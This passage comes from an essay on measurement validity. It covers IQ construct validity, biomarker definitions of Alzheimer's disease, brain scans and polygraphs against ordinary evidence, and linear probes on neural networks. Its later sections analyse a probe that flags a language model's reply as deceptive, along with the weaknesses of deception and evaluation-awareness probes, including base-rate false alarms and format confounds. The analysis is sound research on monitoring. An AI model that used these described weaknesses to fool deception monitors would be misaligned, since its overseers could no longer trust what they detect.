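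In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues examined five sets of intelligence test scores from different generations. They found that a rise in the common factors underlying the scores could not alone explain why scores had increased. The same number of right answers may therefore reflect different abilities in 1950 and 1990, even if the test ranks people well within each generation.

Someone who treats the score as the definition of intelligence can't accept Flynn's explanation or Wicherts's, because both assume that scores can rise by more than intelligence does. If that person instead defined intelligence as rank among contemporaries, average intelligence could never change, whatever happened to schools or diets.

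### How a test earns its name

Psychologists had no perfect standard of intelligence or anxiety to check a test against, and many didn't want to define these things by the score. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) described another way to defend a test. They used "construct" to mean an attribute, such as proneness to anxiety, that people are assumed to have and that is assumed to affect their scores. A construct gets its meaning from a network of claims that connect it to other attributes and to observable things. A test has construct validity to the degree that predictions from this network come true.

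In their imaginary example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That is enough for a tester who only wants to predict sweaty palms, but a tester who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. The scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of the students' tenseness and at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt the students' thinking, which supports the anxiety explanation. It matters as much that the scores hardly correlate with the students' career aims, because a test of ambition should have correlated with those.

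If a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. A tester can therefore always defend a favourite test by blaming the theory. Cronbach and Meehl allow that move, but they require anyone who changes the theory or the scoring to collect fresh data before making new claims. They also insist that researchers validate the inferences drawn from a test, not the test itself, so the same test can support one conclusion but not another.

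Their advice on coaching suggests a way to study the Flynn effect. If coaching raises pupils' scores and also improves their schoolwork, that is evidence in favour of the test. If it only makes them better at taking the test, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. We can likewise check whether generations with higher scores are also better at other things that intelligence is supposed to help with.

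Cronbach and Meehl thought people could legitimately come to trust a test over the standard that first supported it, and they called this lifting ourselves by our bootstraps. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists believed the score and looked for what had misled the teachers, perhaps his personality or study habits.

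Cronbach and Meehl compare the acceptance of Binet's scale with the way thermometers replaced touch, but the comparison is too generous to the intelligence test. They can point out that thermometers made melting points more regular and that physicists found a theory to explain why mercury expands. For Binet's scale, they report only that psychologists came to trust the test over teachers. To justify that change, they would have to show that scores predict something important better than teachers do. Many psychologists have skipped this kind of work. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few of them test quantitatively whether measures relate to one another as theory predicts, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

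People who use a word differently may disagree even when the evidence is good. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks and another also includes suppressed hostility, the same results can convince only the second that a test measures aggressiveness. Neurologists now disagree about Alzheimer's disease in this way.

### From symptoms to plaques

For much of the twentieth century, Alzheimer's disease was a pattern of symptoms (Terman, 2026, *Biomarkers, diagnosis, and the meaning of disease*). Doctors looked for dementia that came on slowly and grew steadily worse, and tried to exclude other causes. Pathologists who examined patients' brains after death found plaques of a protein called amyloid and tangles of another called tau. Doctors can now detect signs of these plaques and tangles in living people through biomarkers, measurable traces in brain scans, spinal fluid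 or blood. These traces often appear many years before symptoms.

In 2018 a group convened by the US National Institute on Aging and the Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, published a framework for researchers that defined Alzheimer's disease by its biology and required abnormal results for both amyloid and tau. *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) lowered the requirement to one abnormal result from a short list. The list includes an amyloid scan, certain ratios of proteins in spinal fluid, and any blood test that detects an abnormal amyloid scan with at least 90% accuracy. The best of these blood tests measure a form of tau called p-tau217. A patient can meet the 2024 criteria without having symptoms. According to the Alzheimer's Association's *Diagnostic criteria guidelines* page, these criteria are intended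 for clinical use as well as research.

Jack and colleagues define Alzheimer's disease as the plaques and tangles, not as a positive test, so a test result can still be wrong. A head injury or poor kidney function can distort some readings, and they suggest reporting results near the cut-off as uncertain. They also checked whether plaques are a good sign that tangles are present too. Among 4,637 people who had symptoms and enough plaques to produce a positive scan, 95% also had substantial tangles at autopsy. Among people with that many plaques but no symptoms, the share was 74% in one collection of brains and 87% in another.

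### Healthy people with positive tests

*Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct* (Dubois, Villain and colleagues, 2024) gave the response of the International Working Group, a rival panel of specialists. In 2007 the group was the first to propose using biomarkers to support a diagnosis in people with symptoms. They accept that the tests detect plaques and tangles, but they object that many healthy people with a positive result will never become ill. They cite an estimate that a 65-year-old man with amyloid in his brain has a 21.9% chance of developing Alzheimer's dementia in his lifetime, 1.7 times the chance for a man without it. If doctors told 100 such men that they had Alzheimer's disease, about 78 would never develop Alzheimer's dementia.

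| | Needed for a diagnosis | A healthy person positive for amyloid only |
|---|---|---|
| Research framework, 2018 | Abnormal amyloid and tau | Does not have the disease |
| Jack and colleagues, 2024 | One abnormal result from the list | Has the disease |
| Dubois and colleagues, 2024 | Impaired thinking or memory, plus biomarkers | Is at risk |

False positives add to the problem. Suppose 200 people in a healthy group of 1,000 have plaques, and a blood test is right for 90% of people with plaques and 90% of people without. It will be positive for 180 of the 200 and for 80 of the other 800, so about three in ten positive results will be wrong.

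Dubois and colleagues also worry about drug trials. Gantenerumab cleared about as much amyloid as aducanumab, a drug American regulators had approved, but it did not help patients clinically. If amyloid defines the disease, a company could argue that a drug which removes it has treated the disease, even if patients' memories are no better. I find this the most convincing of their arguments because it concerns the purpose of the diagnosis.

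The Alzheimer's Association's panel replies that people who test positive but never become ill mostly die of something else first, as people with a slow-growing cancer often do. Jack and colleagues cite Down syndrome as evidence, because it causes the body to make too much amyloid. Nearly everyone with the syndrome has the plaques and tangles by their mid-forties, and one study put their lifetime risk of dementia at 95%. Dubois and colleagues answer that such people, like families with certain rare mutations, are a special case. Jack and colleagues also looked at 34 people who had a positive scan while healthy, later became impaired, and had an autopsy. Thirty-two of them had the full pathology. But this group excluded everyone who had a positive scan and stayed well, so we can't learn from it how many such people there are.

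Sperling (2026), in *Alzheimer's Disease Begins Years Before Symptoms*, defends the panel's position. She concedes that some people who test positive will never become impaired, but argues that waiting for certainty could mean treating people too late. That is a good reason to study early treatment, though doctors already treat high cholesterol to prevent heart attacks without calling it heart disease. She also calls the rival group inconsistent for using the term "presymptomatic Alzheimer disease" for healthy people whose genes make dementia almost certain. The criticism is fair, because the group itself distinguishes disease from risk by how likely symptoms are. According to *Preclinical Disease or Risk Factor?*, Dubois and others acknowledged in 2016 that where to draw this line is a matter of decision.

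### What longer follow-up has shown

More recent results support the biological definition. *The clinical prognosis of cognitively unimpaired individuals with positive PET biomarkers* (Villeneuve, 2025) describes two studies from 2022 in which about half of healthy people with positive scans for both amyloid and tau became impaired within a few years, while those with amyloid alone were at no greater risk than people with neither. Villeneuve's team then followed one group of volunteers for another 2.4 years. By the end, everyone with both proteins had developed mild impairment or dementia, and the share among those with amyloid alone had risen from 9% to 42%. The exact percentages would fit a group of 33 people, with cases rising from 3 to 14, so the figures are rough. Mild impairment also does not always lead to dementia.

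The risk also depends on the amount of amyloid. For a 65-year-old woman with APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk, *Absolute risk of cognitive impairment by AD amyloid stages* (Hu, 2025) gives a lifetime risk of 41% if her amyloid level is low, 61% if it is moderate and 76% if it is high. We can't compare these figures directly with the 21.9%, which is for men regardless of their genes, but they show how much information about risk is lost when a result is reported only as "positive".

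The two panels still disagree about the name, but both advise against testing healthy people outside research. That advice is becoming harder to enforce. National Geographic's *What Alzheimer's Blood Tests Can't Tell You About Your Dementia Risk* (2026) reports that American regulators have cleared four blood tests, two of them in August 2026. The tests are meant for people with symptoms, but Boston 25 News' *Want to lower your risk of dementia?* reports that people without symptoms seek them out, and that some laboratories and online services sell their own tests.

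### Earned and stipulated definitions

A stipulation is a decision to use a word in a certain way. It can't be false, but it gives us no information about whatever the word used to name. Boring's definition of intelligence as what the tests test was a stipulation, and it was harmless as long as readers remembered that. A redefinition is justified when there is evidence that the new test is a better guide than the old signs to what people were already asking about.

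Part of that evidence is better prediction. If people have no symptoms, doctors can't use symptoms to predict who will become ill, but they can predict it quite well from scans for amyloid and tau together. The new test should also explain the errors doctors made using the old signs. Other diseases can produce the same symptoms as Alzheimer's, and the same plaques and tangles can first affect a patient's vision or language instead of memory. Doctors who relied on symptoms alone would therefore have grouped some patients wrongly, and the biological definition explains why.

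The new definition is harder to defend for healthy people who test positive. The claim that they would have become ill if they had lived longer resembles the claim that people who woke from REM sleep and reported no dream had forgotten one. But such an explanation is respectable if it makes a further prediction that could fail. This one predicts that more positive people will become ill the longer researchers follow them, and in Villeneuve's group more did. If the share of people with amyloid alone who became ill had stayed at 9%, the explanation would have looked much weaker. So the new definition seems justified for people with both amyloid and widespread tau, whom Dubois and colleagues are also willing to describe as having presymptomatic disease. For people with amyloid alone, it is still closer to a stipulation.

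People who change a definition have to say so, or others will keep drawing the old conclusions from the word. Boring said so, and Jack and colleagues say so at length. But a statement in a journal doesn't reach everyone who hears the diagnosis. To most people, "Alzheimer's disease" means losing their memory and eventually their independence, and a healthy man of 65 given the diagnosis will probably expect both. His doctor could instead tell him that he has amyloid in his brain and roughly a one in five chance of dementia.

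## When an instrument contradicts ordinary evidence, which should be believed?

A healthy man with amyloid in his brain can accept both the scan and his good memory if his doctor tells him only that he is at risk. In other cases, an instrument and ordinary evidence can't both be right. For example, a scanner may show the brain activity that goes with pain while the patient sincerely denies that anything hurts, or a polygraph may indicate that an employee is lying when nothing in her record suggests it. Some scientists and lawyers think people should usually believe the ordinary evidence in these cases, because nobody could have trusted the instrument without it.

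### The argument from calibration

Before anyone can rely on an instrument, someone has to calibrate it by checking its readings on cases whose true values people know or agree on. For pain, dishonesty or awareness, people mostly settle those values by reports and behaviour. The argument from calibration has three premises:

1. The only reason to trust the instrument is that its readings matched ordinary evidence when someone compared them.
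2. An instrument can't be more accurate than the evidence used to calibrate it.
3. The ordinary evidence is as good in the disputed case as it was during calibration.

If all three are true, we should believe the ordinary evidence whenever it conflicts with the instrument, because we have no independent reason to trust the instrument.

Jack and Roepstorff (2003), in *Why Trust the Subject?*, argue that researchers must validate objective measures of conscious experience against people's reports, "and not vice versa", and should lean towards the reports when the evidence is balanced. The law professor Stephen Morse takes a firmer position on courtroom evidence in the essay collection *Using Imaging to Identify Deceit* (Bizzi, Hyman and colleagues, 2009). If a brain scan and a defendant's behaviour conflict, he writes, "we must believe the behavioral evidence".

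Morse points out that someone with no back pain and no stiffness has no clinically significant back problem, however bad her spine looks on a scan. This is convincing because pain and stiffness are what doctors mean by a back problem. The scan may still be right about her spine. But we can't infer from this example what to do when behaviour is only a symptom of the thing being measured.

Morse's other example comes from a criminal case he consulted on. The defendant claimed that she was too unintelligent to have formed the intent that the offence required, and IQ tests put her in the mid-60s. Morse asked whether she had ever taken a screening test for a job or gone to meetings with her children's teachers. The answers showed that her intelligence was far above average. Her behaviour was better evidence than the IQ tests because it came from several independent sources and she had an obvious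 motive to fail the tests. Behaviour does not always outweigh a test score. If she had scored 140, one teacher's impression that she was slow would have been weak evidence against the score, since people can fake a low score much more easily than a high one.

### Where the premises fail

The second premise is false whenever calibration averages out random errors. Suppose postal clerks guess the weights of parcels by hand, and each guess is typically off by 200 grams, as often too high as too low. An instrument maker collects 100 guesses for each parcel and uses the averages to mark the scale on a spring balance. If the errors are independent, the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses, so the averages are typically off by only 20 grams. If one clerk later disagrees with the balance by 300 grams, the clerk is almost certainly wrong, even though the balance's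 scale is based entirely on clerks' guesses.

Averaging people's judgments doesn't remove errors they all share. A large parcel feels lighter than a small one of the same weight, so the average guess for large parcels will be too low, and a balance adjusted to match those guesses would also read too low. Similarly, if the people who labelled a probe's training examples tended to mistake bad news for dishonesty, more labels would only train the probe to reproduce their mistake more precisely.

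The instrument can also be noisier than the ordinary evidence. The neurologist Marcus Raichle explains in Bizzi and colleagues' collection that published brain images usually average data from a group of people, and that an image from one person looks nothing like them. In the same collection, Nancy Kanwisher describes judging from single trials whether a volunteer in a scanner was imagining a face or a place. She was right more than 80% of the time, but she had chosen cooperative volunteers who were good at imagining things, and had used two categories that specific brain areas process. One reading from an uncooperative suspect would deserve much less trust.

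The first premise fails when an instrument responds to something that also causes many other signs, as a thermometer does. Jack and Roepstorff give a psychological example, which is an exception to their own rule. Someone may sincerely deny being angry because all his attention is on whatever is annoying him. If he is behaving angrily and later says that he was angry, the best explanation is that the denial was mistaken. Anger explains the behaviour, the later admission and even the denial. A reading from an instrument that detected anger would then be further evidence that he was angry.

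Researchers can be wrong about what an instrument responds to. For decades, psychologists who studied awareness showed people things that were hard to see and made them choose between possible answers. When people denied having seen anything but chose correctly more often than chance, the psychologists treated the choices as the objective measure of awareness and the reports as invalid. According to Jack and Roepstorff, it took about 50 years for researchers to realise that unconscious information had been improving the choices, which meant the reports had been the better guide to awareness.

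People who say they remember a picture vividly don't remember it more accurately, and many psychologists took this as evidence that people can't describe their own experience. Jack and Roepstorff point out that the memories may really be vivid, and that vivid memories may not be more accurate. A brain recording gave some support to a related idea about perception. People looked at pictures that were hard to make out, and activity over the visual part of the brain was higher when they reported a vivid image, even if they had misidentified the picture.

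The third premise fails when something blocks ordinary evidence in the disputed case. A paralysed patient can't squeeze a doctor's hand, and a competent liar shows no signs of lying. But we need some reason besides the instrument's reading to believe that the evidence is blocked. Otherwise anyone could explain away any conflict by claiming a blockage, as sleep researchers did when they attributed missing dream reports to forgetting.

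### A brain scanner that contradicts a sincere report

Philosophers have imagined an extreme case of this conflict using a cerebroscope, a scanner that reads people's mental states from their brains. Suppose its readings have matched people's reports of pain a million times, but then a man who understands the word "pain" sincerely denies that he is in pain while the scanner shows the activity that has always gone with pain.

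Some philosophers think that the man can't be wrong, because beliefs about one's own present pains are incorrigible. Langland-Hassan, in *Pain and Incorrigibility*, uses that word to mean that the belief can't be false. Others mean only that nobody else can convincingly show that it is false. If the man can't be wrong, the scanner's makers have found an exception to their correlation, even if it held a million times before.

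David Armstrong, an Australian philosopher who held that mental states are brain states, argued in the 1960s that being in pain and being aware of it are different states, so one could occur without the other. A brain technician with a good enough theory could then have grounds to tell someone that their sincere report was mistaken.

In *What Certainty Teaches*, Bogardus uses this reasoning to argue that a person is not a brain. He is certain that he isn't in fierce pain. If he were a brain, introspection might be a chain of causes that could go wrong, and he could get good evidence that it had. He would then have no right to be certain. He thinks he clearly does have that right, so he concludes that he is not a brain. A materialist can reply that feeling certain is compatible with a tiny chance of error, and that Armstrong denied precisely this right to complete certainty. Fierce pain is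 the hardest case for this reply, because it is difficult to imagine having it without noticing. The reply is much easier to accept for a dull ache or a bad mood.

The American philosopher Richard Rorty thought both sides had misunderstood where the authority of reports comes from. *Rorty's Mark of the Mental and His Disappearance Theory* (Sikora) explains that Rorty claimed only that people currently treat sincere reports of thoughts and sensations as incorrigible. This practice can change. If cerebroscopes became reliable and cheap, people might start to accept their readings over reports. Tortoreto (2024) writes in *Privileged Accessibility as Incorrigibility* that Rorty considered incorrigibility the best candidate for what makes something mental. So he thought a change in the practice could eventually leave people with no use for the idea of a mental event.

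Rorty may be right that people could come to trust a cerebroscope over a person's own report of pain, but that doesn't tell us whether they should. Suppose a patient screams during surgery that he can feel the knife, while the cerebroscope shows no pain. If the anaesthetist's profession has agreed to go by the cerebroscope, she can follow the rules and carry on. But her job is to prevent pain, and the agreement gives no reason to think that he isn't feeling it.

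Armstrong seems right that a sincere report could be wrong, but a mismatch with the scanner isn't enough to show that it is. We would need other signs, as in the case of anger. If the man who denies being in pain also walks normally and sleeps well, the better explanation is that he is an exception to the correlation the scanner relies on. If he winces, guards his side and later admits that it had hurt all day, the scanner was probably right.

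How far to trust a person's report also depends on what the report is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who asked shoppers why they had chosen a particular pair of stockings. The position of the stockings on display had influenced the choice, but the shoppers were unaware of this and denied it when it was suggested. Yet Nisbett and Wilson thought that people could know their present sensations with "near certainty". These claims are consistent because a shopper can't feel the cause of her choice and has to guess at it much as an onlooker would. Hare and Vincent (2016) similarly conclude in *Happiness, cerebroscopes and incorrigibility* that scientists can sometimes correct people about their happiness but can't do without people's own reports.

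### Following commands without moving

In 2006, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues reported a case in which a patient's brain scans conflicted with her behaviour. Doctors had diagnosed the brain-injured woman as vegetative, a state in which patients are sometimes awake but show no sign of awareness. The researchers put her in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain. They asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds and then rest, and at other times to imagine walking around her house. Activity rose during the tennis task in an area that people use to imagine coordinated movements, and during the house task in areas that they use to find their way around. Her brain responses were statistically indistinguishable from those of 12 healthy volunteers.

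Critics objected that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered this activity automatically. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, replied that automatic responses to words typically last a few seconds and occur in areas that process words. The patient's activity lasted for the full 30 seconds, until the next instruction, and occurred in other areas. The researchers also played sentences such as "The man played tennis" to a healthy volunteer who had not been told to imagine anything, and found no sustained activity in any of those areas.

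This is a good control, but it involved only one volunteer with an uninjured brain. The critics Parashkev Nachev and Masud Husain argued that brain activity isn't sufficient evidence of a behaviour unless someone has shown that the activity can't occur without the behaviour. Owen and colleagues dismissed this as impossible to test because it would take an infinite number of experiments. That objection is fair if the critics were demanding proof, but researchers could still estimate how often the pattern appears in people who are not following an instruction. One volunteer is too few to distinguish a rate of one in ten from one in a thousand.

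The case is still much stronger than most conflicts between scans and behaviour. Doctors already knew that a brain injury can take away movement, so they had a reason independent of the scan to doubt that the patient's lack of response meant a lack of awareness. The scan also didn't require a new definition of awareness. Doctors test for awareness at the bedside by giving a command and watching for a response, and Owen's team also gave commands but looked for the response in the brain. They were in effect collecting ordinary evidence in a different way, as sleep researchers did when lucid dreamers signalled with their eyes.

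*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) collected results from 353 adults at six centres. Staff examined each patient at the bedside without knowing the scan results. The researchers then used functional MRI, electrodes on the scalp (EEG) or both to look for responses to commands such as "imagine opening and closing your hand".

| Response to commands at the bedside | Patients | Responded on MRI or EEG | Did not |
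|---|---|---|---|
| None | 241 | 60 (25%) | 181 |
| Yes | 112 | 43 (38%) | 69 |

About a quarter of the unresponsive patients, 60 people, seem to have followed commands in their heads. Just over half of them had already shown other signs of awareness, such as following something with their eyes. The rest had a diagnosis of coma or vegetative state.

The table's second row shows that 69 of the 112 patients who could follow a command at the bedside, or 62%, failed the scanner test. When the centres tried their methods on small groups of healthy volunteers, between 70% and 100% responded, so some healthy people failed too. Imagining tennis on command for several minutes takes more memory and concentration than squeezing a hand once. Because a carelessly analysed scan can show apparent activity even in a dead salmon, the researchers had also set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false positives.

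A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a patient is unconscious. Suppose 100 of 300 unresponsive patients can follow commands, and the test misses 62% of them, as it did with the responsive patients. If it never gives a false alarm, 262 patients will test negative, and 62 of those can follow commands. A negative result lowers the chance that a patient can follow commands from one in three to only about one in four. A positive result is much more informative. If the test gives a false alarm for 1% of the other 200 patients, 40 patients will test positive, and 38 of them can follow commands.

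However, nobody has measured the 1% directly, and the MRI and EEG tests agreed poorly with each other. Bodien and colleagues calculated their agreement at between 0.02 and 0.04, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Frequent misses or awareness that came and went between tests would lower the agreement, but the researchers also allow that the two methods may not measure the same thing. The share of unresponsive patients who tested positive also ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, perhaps because the centres recruited different patients and used different tasks. So there is very good evidence that some unresponsive patients are aware, but weaker evidence that any particular patient with one positive result is aware.

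### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

A polygraph records bodily changes such as heart rate while someone answers questions, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. American security agencies use it to screen their staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence and found that polygraphs can detect lies about a specific incident "well above chance, though well below perfection". It then calculated what would happen if an agency used a polygraph to look for 10 spies among 10,000 employees.

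The committee generously assumed an accuracy of 0.90. This means that if we picked one spy and one loyal employee at random, the spy would have the more suspicious result 90% of the time. The agency would still have to decide how suspicious a result counts as failing:

| | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| High threshold | 2 | 39 | 8 |

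With the low threshold, only one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. The high threshold raises this to one in 20, but most of the spies pass. At the high threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but an agency would classify 99.9% correctly by assuming that everyone is loyal.

The problem is mainly that spies are rare. If half of the 10,000 people were guilty, as might be true among criminal suspects, between 83% and 98% of those who failed the same test would be guilty. In another of the National Research Council's examples, a less accurate polygraph identifies a suspect as deceptive. This result raises the chance that he is guilty to 81% if it was already 50%, but only to 0.4% if he was one of 1,000 employees, one of whom was a spy. The base rate, or how common the condition is in the group, affects the result much more than the threshold or the accuracy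 of the test.

How much weight a test result deserves depends partly on what we knew before the test, which is also ordinary evidence and differs from case to case. An agency that knows almost all of its staff are loyal should usually disbelieve a failed polygraph. A detective with two suspects, one of whom must be guilty, could reasonably give the same result much more weight. The argument from calibration does not account for these differences, because it compares the instrument with ordinary evidence in general.

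Repeating the test won't solve the problem, because many of the errors aren't random. Fear of being judged deceptive produces the same bodily changes as deception, and a nervous employee will probably be nervous again next week. The committee cites evidence that truthful people from stigmatised groups may also show these changes. It advises agencies to treat a failed test, at most, as a reason to investigate further. Doctors often treat imperfect screening tests this way, but they can usually follow up with a more accurate test, and no such test exists for lying.

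A polygraph can also seem more accurate than it is. Raichle, who sat on the committee, notes that guilty people often confess if they believe a machine can detect their lies, and that a chair wired to some electrical equipment would work just as well. Such a confession is good evidence of guilt, but not that the device can detect lies. The committee found similar problems in studies of real investigations, where examiners often knew the other evidence in the case and researchers often lacked an independent way to establish the truth.

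The best threshold depends on which mistake does more harm. In Bizzi and colleagues' collection, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong cites a brain-scan lie detector with an error rate of 31% in one direction and 16% in the other, and considers how courts might use such a test. An innocent defendant could go to prison because of a false alarm when the prosecutor tests his alibi witness, or because of a missed lie when he tests a witness who is lying about him. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish between these two mistakes.

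### One deceptive transcript in a thousand

In the refund case, the probe gave a deception score of 0.97 to a reply that looked honest, but the chance that the reply was deceptive could be far lower than 97%. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the model's transcripts is deceptive, and that a score this high occurs in 90% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones. Before anyone looks at the score, the odds of deception are 1 to 999. The score is 90 times as common in deceptive transcripts as in honest ones, so it raises the odds to 90 to 999, or a chance of about 8%.

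Out of 100,000 transcripts, 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so 90 of the 1,089 flagged transcripts are deceptive.

The probe was very informative, raising the chance of deception from 0.1% to 8%, but the reply is still probably honest. To make deception as likely as not, the developer would need further evidence that is about 11 times as common in deceptive transcripts as in honest ones. To reach 90%, the evidence would have to be 100 times as common.

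Checking the fare rules might provide this, but rereading the reply probably won't. Suppose the developer finds that the model had opened a page listing an exception that would have allowed the refund. If the model leaves out something like this in 60% of deceptive transcripts and, by oversight, in 2% of honest ones, the odds of deception rise by another factor of 30, to 2,700 to 999, or a chance of about 73%. Suppose instead that the developer checks every rule and finds nothing missing. If only 10% of deceptive transcripts would pass this check, compared with 98% of honest ones, the chance falls to just under 1%, and the probe's score would look like a false alarm.

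The developer can multiply the factors like this only if the new evidence doesn't share the probe's mistakes. A second probe trained on the same examples might respond to the same mixture of money and bad news, so its agreement would add little evidence. A reviewer who has already seen the score of 0.97 may also be quicker to find something suspicious, as polygraph examiners may be when they know the rest of the case.

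The chance of deception also depends on why the developer looked at this transcript. If the customer had complained that the model misled her, and one in ten such complaints were justified, the odds of deception before seeing the score would be 1 to 9. The same score would then raise the chance of deception to about 91%. A developer who runs the probe on every conversation is in the security agency's position, while one who runs it only on complaints is closer to the detective.

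All of this depends on the 90% and the 1%, which the developer can only estimate from transcripts where someone has established the truth independently of the probe. If honest conversations about refunds set off the probe 2% of the time instead of 1%, the chance of deception in the original case falls from 8% to 4%. The developer can measure that rate by fully checking many ordinary refund answers. The 90% is harder to be sure of because it comes from lies that were already known, and the probe may do worse on lies nobody has noticed.

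## What does a probe on a neural network measure?

The developer in the refund case can estimate how often the deception probe gives a false alarm without knowing what the probe responds to. But the estimate holds only for conversations like the ones someone checked. To predict how the probe will behave on other conversations, the developer has to find out what it learned from its training examples, which they can't tell from its accuracy alone.

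### From labelled examples to a score

To build a linear probe, the simplest kind, a researcher collects examples whose labels she knows, such as 500 dishonest answers and 500 honest ones. She runs each one through the network and records the activation h at a chosen layer. The probe has one weight for every number in the activation, written together as w, and one extra number b. It computes:

score = σ(w·h + b)

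Here w·h means multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding up the results. The probe then adds b, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose an activation has only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, their weights are 1.5, 0.5 and −2, and b is 0.5. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 2, which gives a score of 0.88. The refund transcript's score of 0.97 corresponds to a total of about 3.5.

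Training finds good values for w and b without changing the network. For each example, the researcher's program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A score of 0.97 gets a penalty of 0.03 if the answer was dishonest, but 3.5 if it was honest. The program adjusts w and b in small steps to reduce the average penalty.

A probe's accuracy on its own training examples means very little. A probe on an activation of 5,000 numbers has 5,000 weights to adjust, so it can almost always fit 700 examples perfectly, even if someone labelled them by tossing a coin. Researchers therefore set some examples aside and report the accuracy on those.

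A probe's high accuracy on held-out examples shows that the label can be decoded from the activations, at least for similar examples. But the probe may be responding to something that usually accompanies the labeled property rather than to the property itself. The network also may not use the information. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

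Low accuracy is even less informative, because the property may be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or at a different layer. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of how to detect whether a model saw test questions during training, therefore treats a failed probe as only weak evidence that the property is absent.

### Deception and role-play in 95% of the examples

Suppose the researcher got most of her dishonest answers by asking the model to play a character who lies. Her 1,000 examples might look like this:

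| | Role-play prompt | Ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answer | 475 | 25 |
| Honest answer | 25 | 475 |

A probe that detects only whether the prompt asks for role-play will be right 950 times, an accuracy of 95%. Testing it on held-out examples doesn't help, because they come from the same collection and contain the same coincidence. But if she tests the probe on 250 examples of each of the four kinds, it will be right about half the time, no better than guessing.

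Training may even favor the wrong property. If role-play leaves a clearer trace in the activations than deception does, training can reduce the penalty faster by fitting the probe to role-play. The researcher could have noticed this by checking the 50 exceptions in her original data, because a probe that detects only role-play misclassifies all of them.

Real probes face the same risk. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight existing probes on role-played personas and reports that how well they separate the intended concept from others depends on the make-up of their training data. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes meant to measure how well someone writes a foreign language tended to pick up the language and topic of the text instead, and were less accurate on new collections of texts.

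### Perfect accuracy on three kinds of reasoning

In an extreme case, the property a probe is meant to detect coincides with another property in every example. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether a probe could identify the kind of reasoning a task called for. They gave the language model Qwen3-14B three sets of 250 tasks, one each for deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from patterns) and abduction (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 classified the tasks with 100% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

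Each kind of task came from a different benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The abductive questions offered two possible answers and the others offered four, and the benchmarks also differed in vocabulary and subject. A probe trained to identify the benchmark also scored 100%, because labeling the tasks by benchmark divided them exactly as labeling them by kind did.

Sahoo and colleagues then removed everything in the activations that they could predict linearly from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, and they concluded that the separation was "entirely driven by format confounds".

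This conclusion is too strong. Removing what the benchmark predicts amounts to subtracting each benchmark's average activation. Since all the deductive tasks came from one benchmark, the subtraction would also remove anything they shared because they required deduction. A linear probe would therefore fall to chance even if the model represented the three kinds of reasoning differently. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and suggest that future work remove only the effects of the number of options and the response length.

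They had other reasons to doubt that the model reasoned in three different ways. Its written reasoning resembled a description of the intended kind in 42.5% of cases, not far above the 33.3% expected by chance, though similarity to a short description is a crude measure. Changing the activations along the directions that separated the tasks had no significantly greater effect than changing them in random directions, but this test used at most 15 tasks. All the results come from one model with its extended reasoning switched off. The study therefore leaves open whether the model has separate kinds of reasoning, but it shows that a probe can reach 100% accuracy on a design that could not have provided evidence of them.

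The remedy is to collect examples in which the property varies independently of the features that usually accompany it. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) did this for probes that detect whether a model treats a prompt as a test. Such probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat, which also differ in format. Devbunova used rewritten prompts to separate format from context, tested probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that the standard probes mainly tracked format. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), training on pairs that removed the correlation between format and context recovered a genuine signal about context. The standard probes had therefore missed a property that could be decoded from the same network. Anthropic trained its probe for Mythos Preview on prompts that did and did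 not announce a test, so that probe might also have responded partly to the wording of the announcement.

### Why a more powerful probe proves less

A probe needn't be linear. A researcher can use a small neural network instead, which can combine the numbers in an activation in more complicated ways. This often raises the accuracy, but some of the computation needed to predict the label may then happen in the probe rather than in the network being studied.

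In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, the blogger Sean Goedecke imagines a mind-reader who knows German examining someone who can't recognise a German verb. The mind-reader could still find a pattern in the person's brain that occurs whenever the person looks at a German verb, by combining the brain's responses to particular sequences of letters. Only the mind-reader knows which sequences are verbs. Goedecke argues that a very capable probe could likewise find a pattern for beliefs about other people's beliefs in a model too simple to have that concept.

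The general argument goes roughly like this:

1. An activation often preserves nearly all the information in the input.
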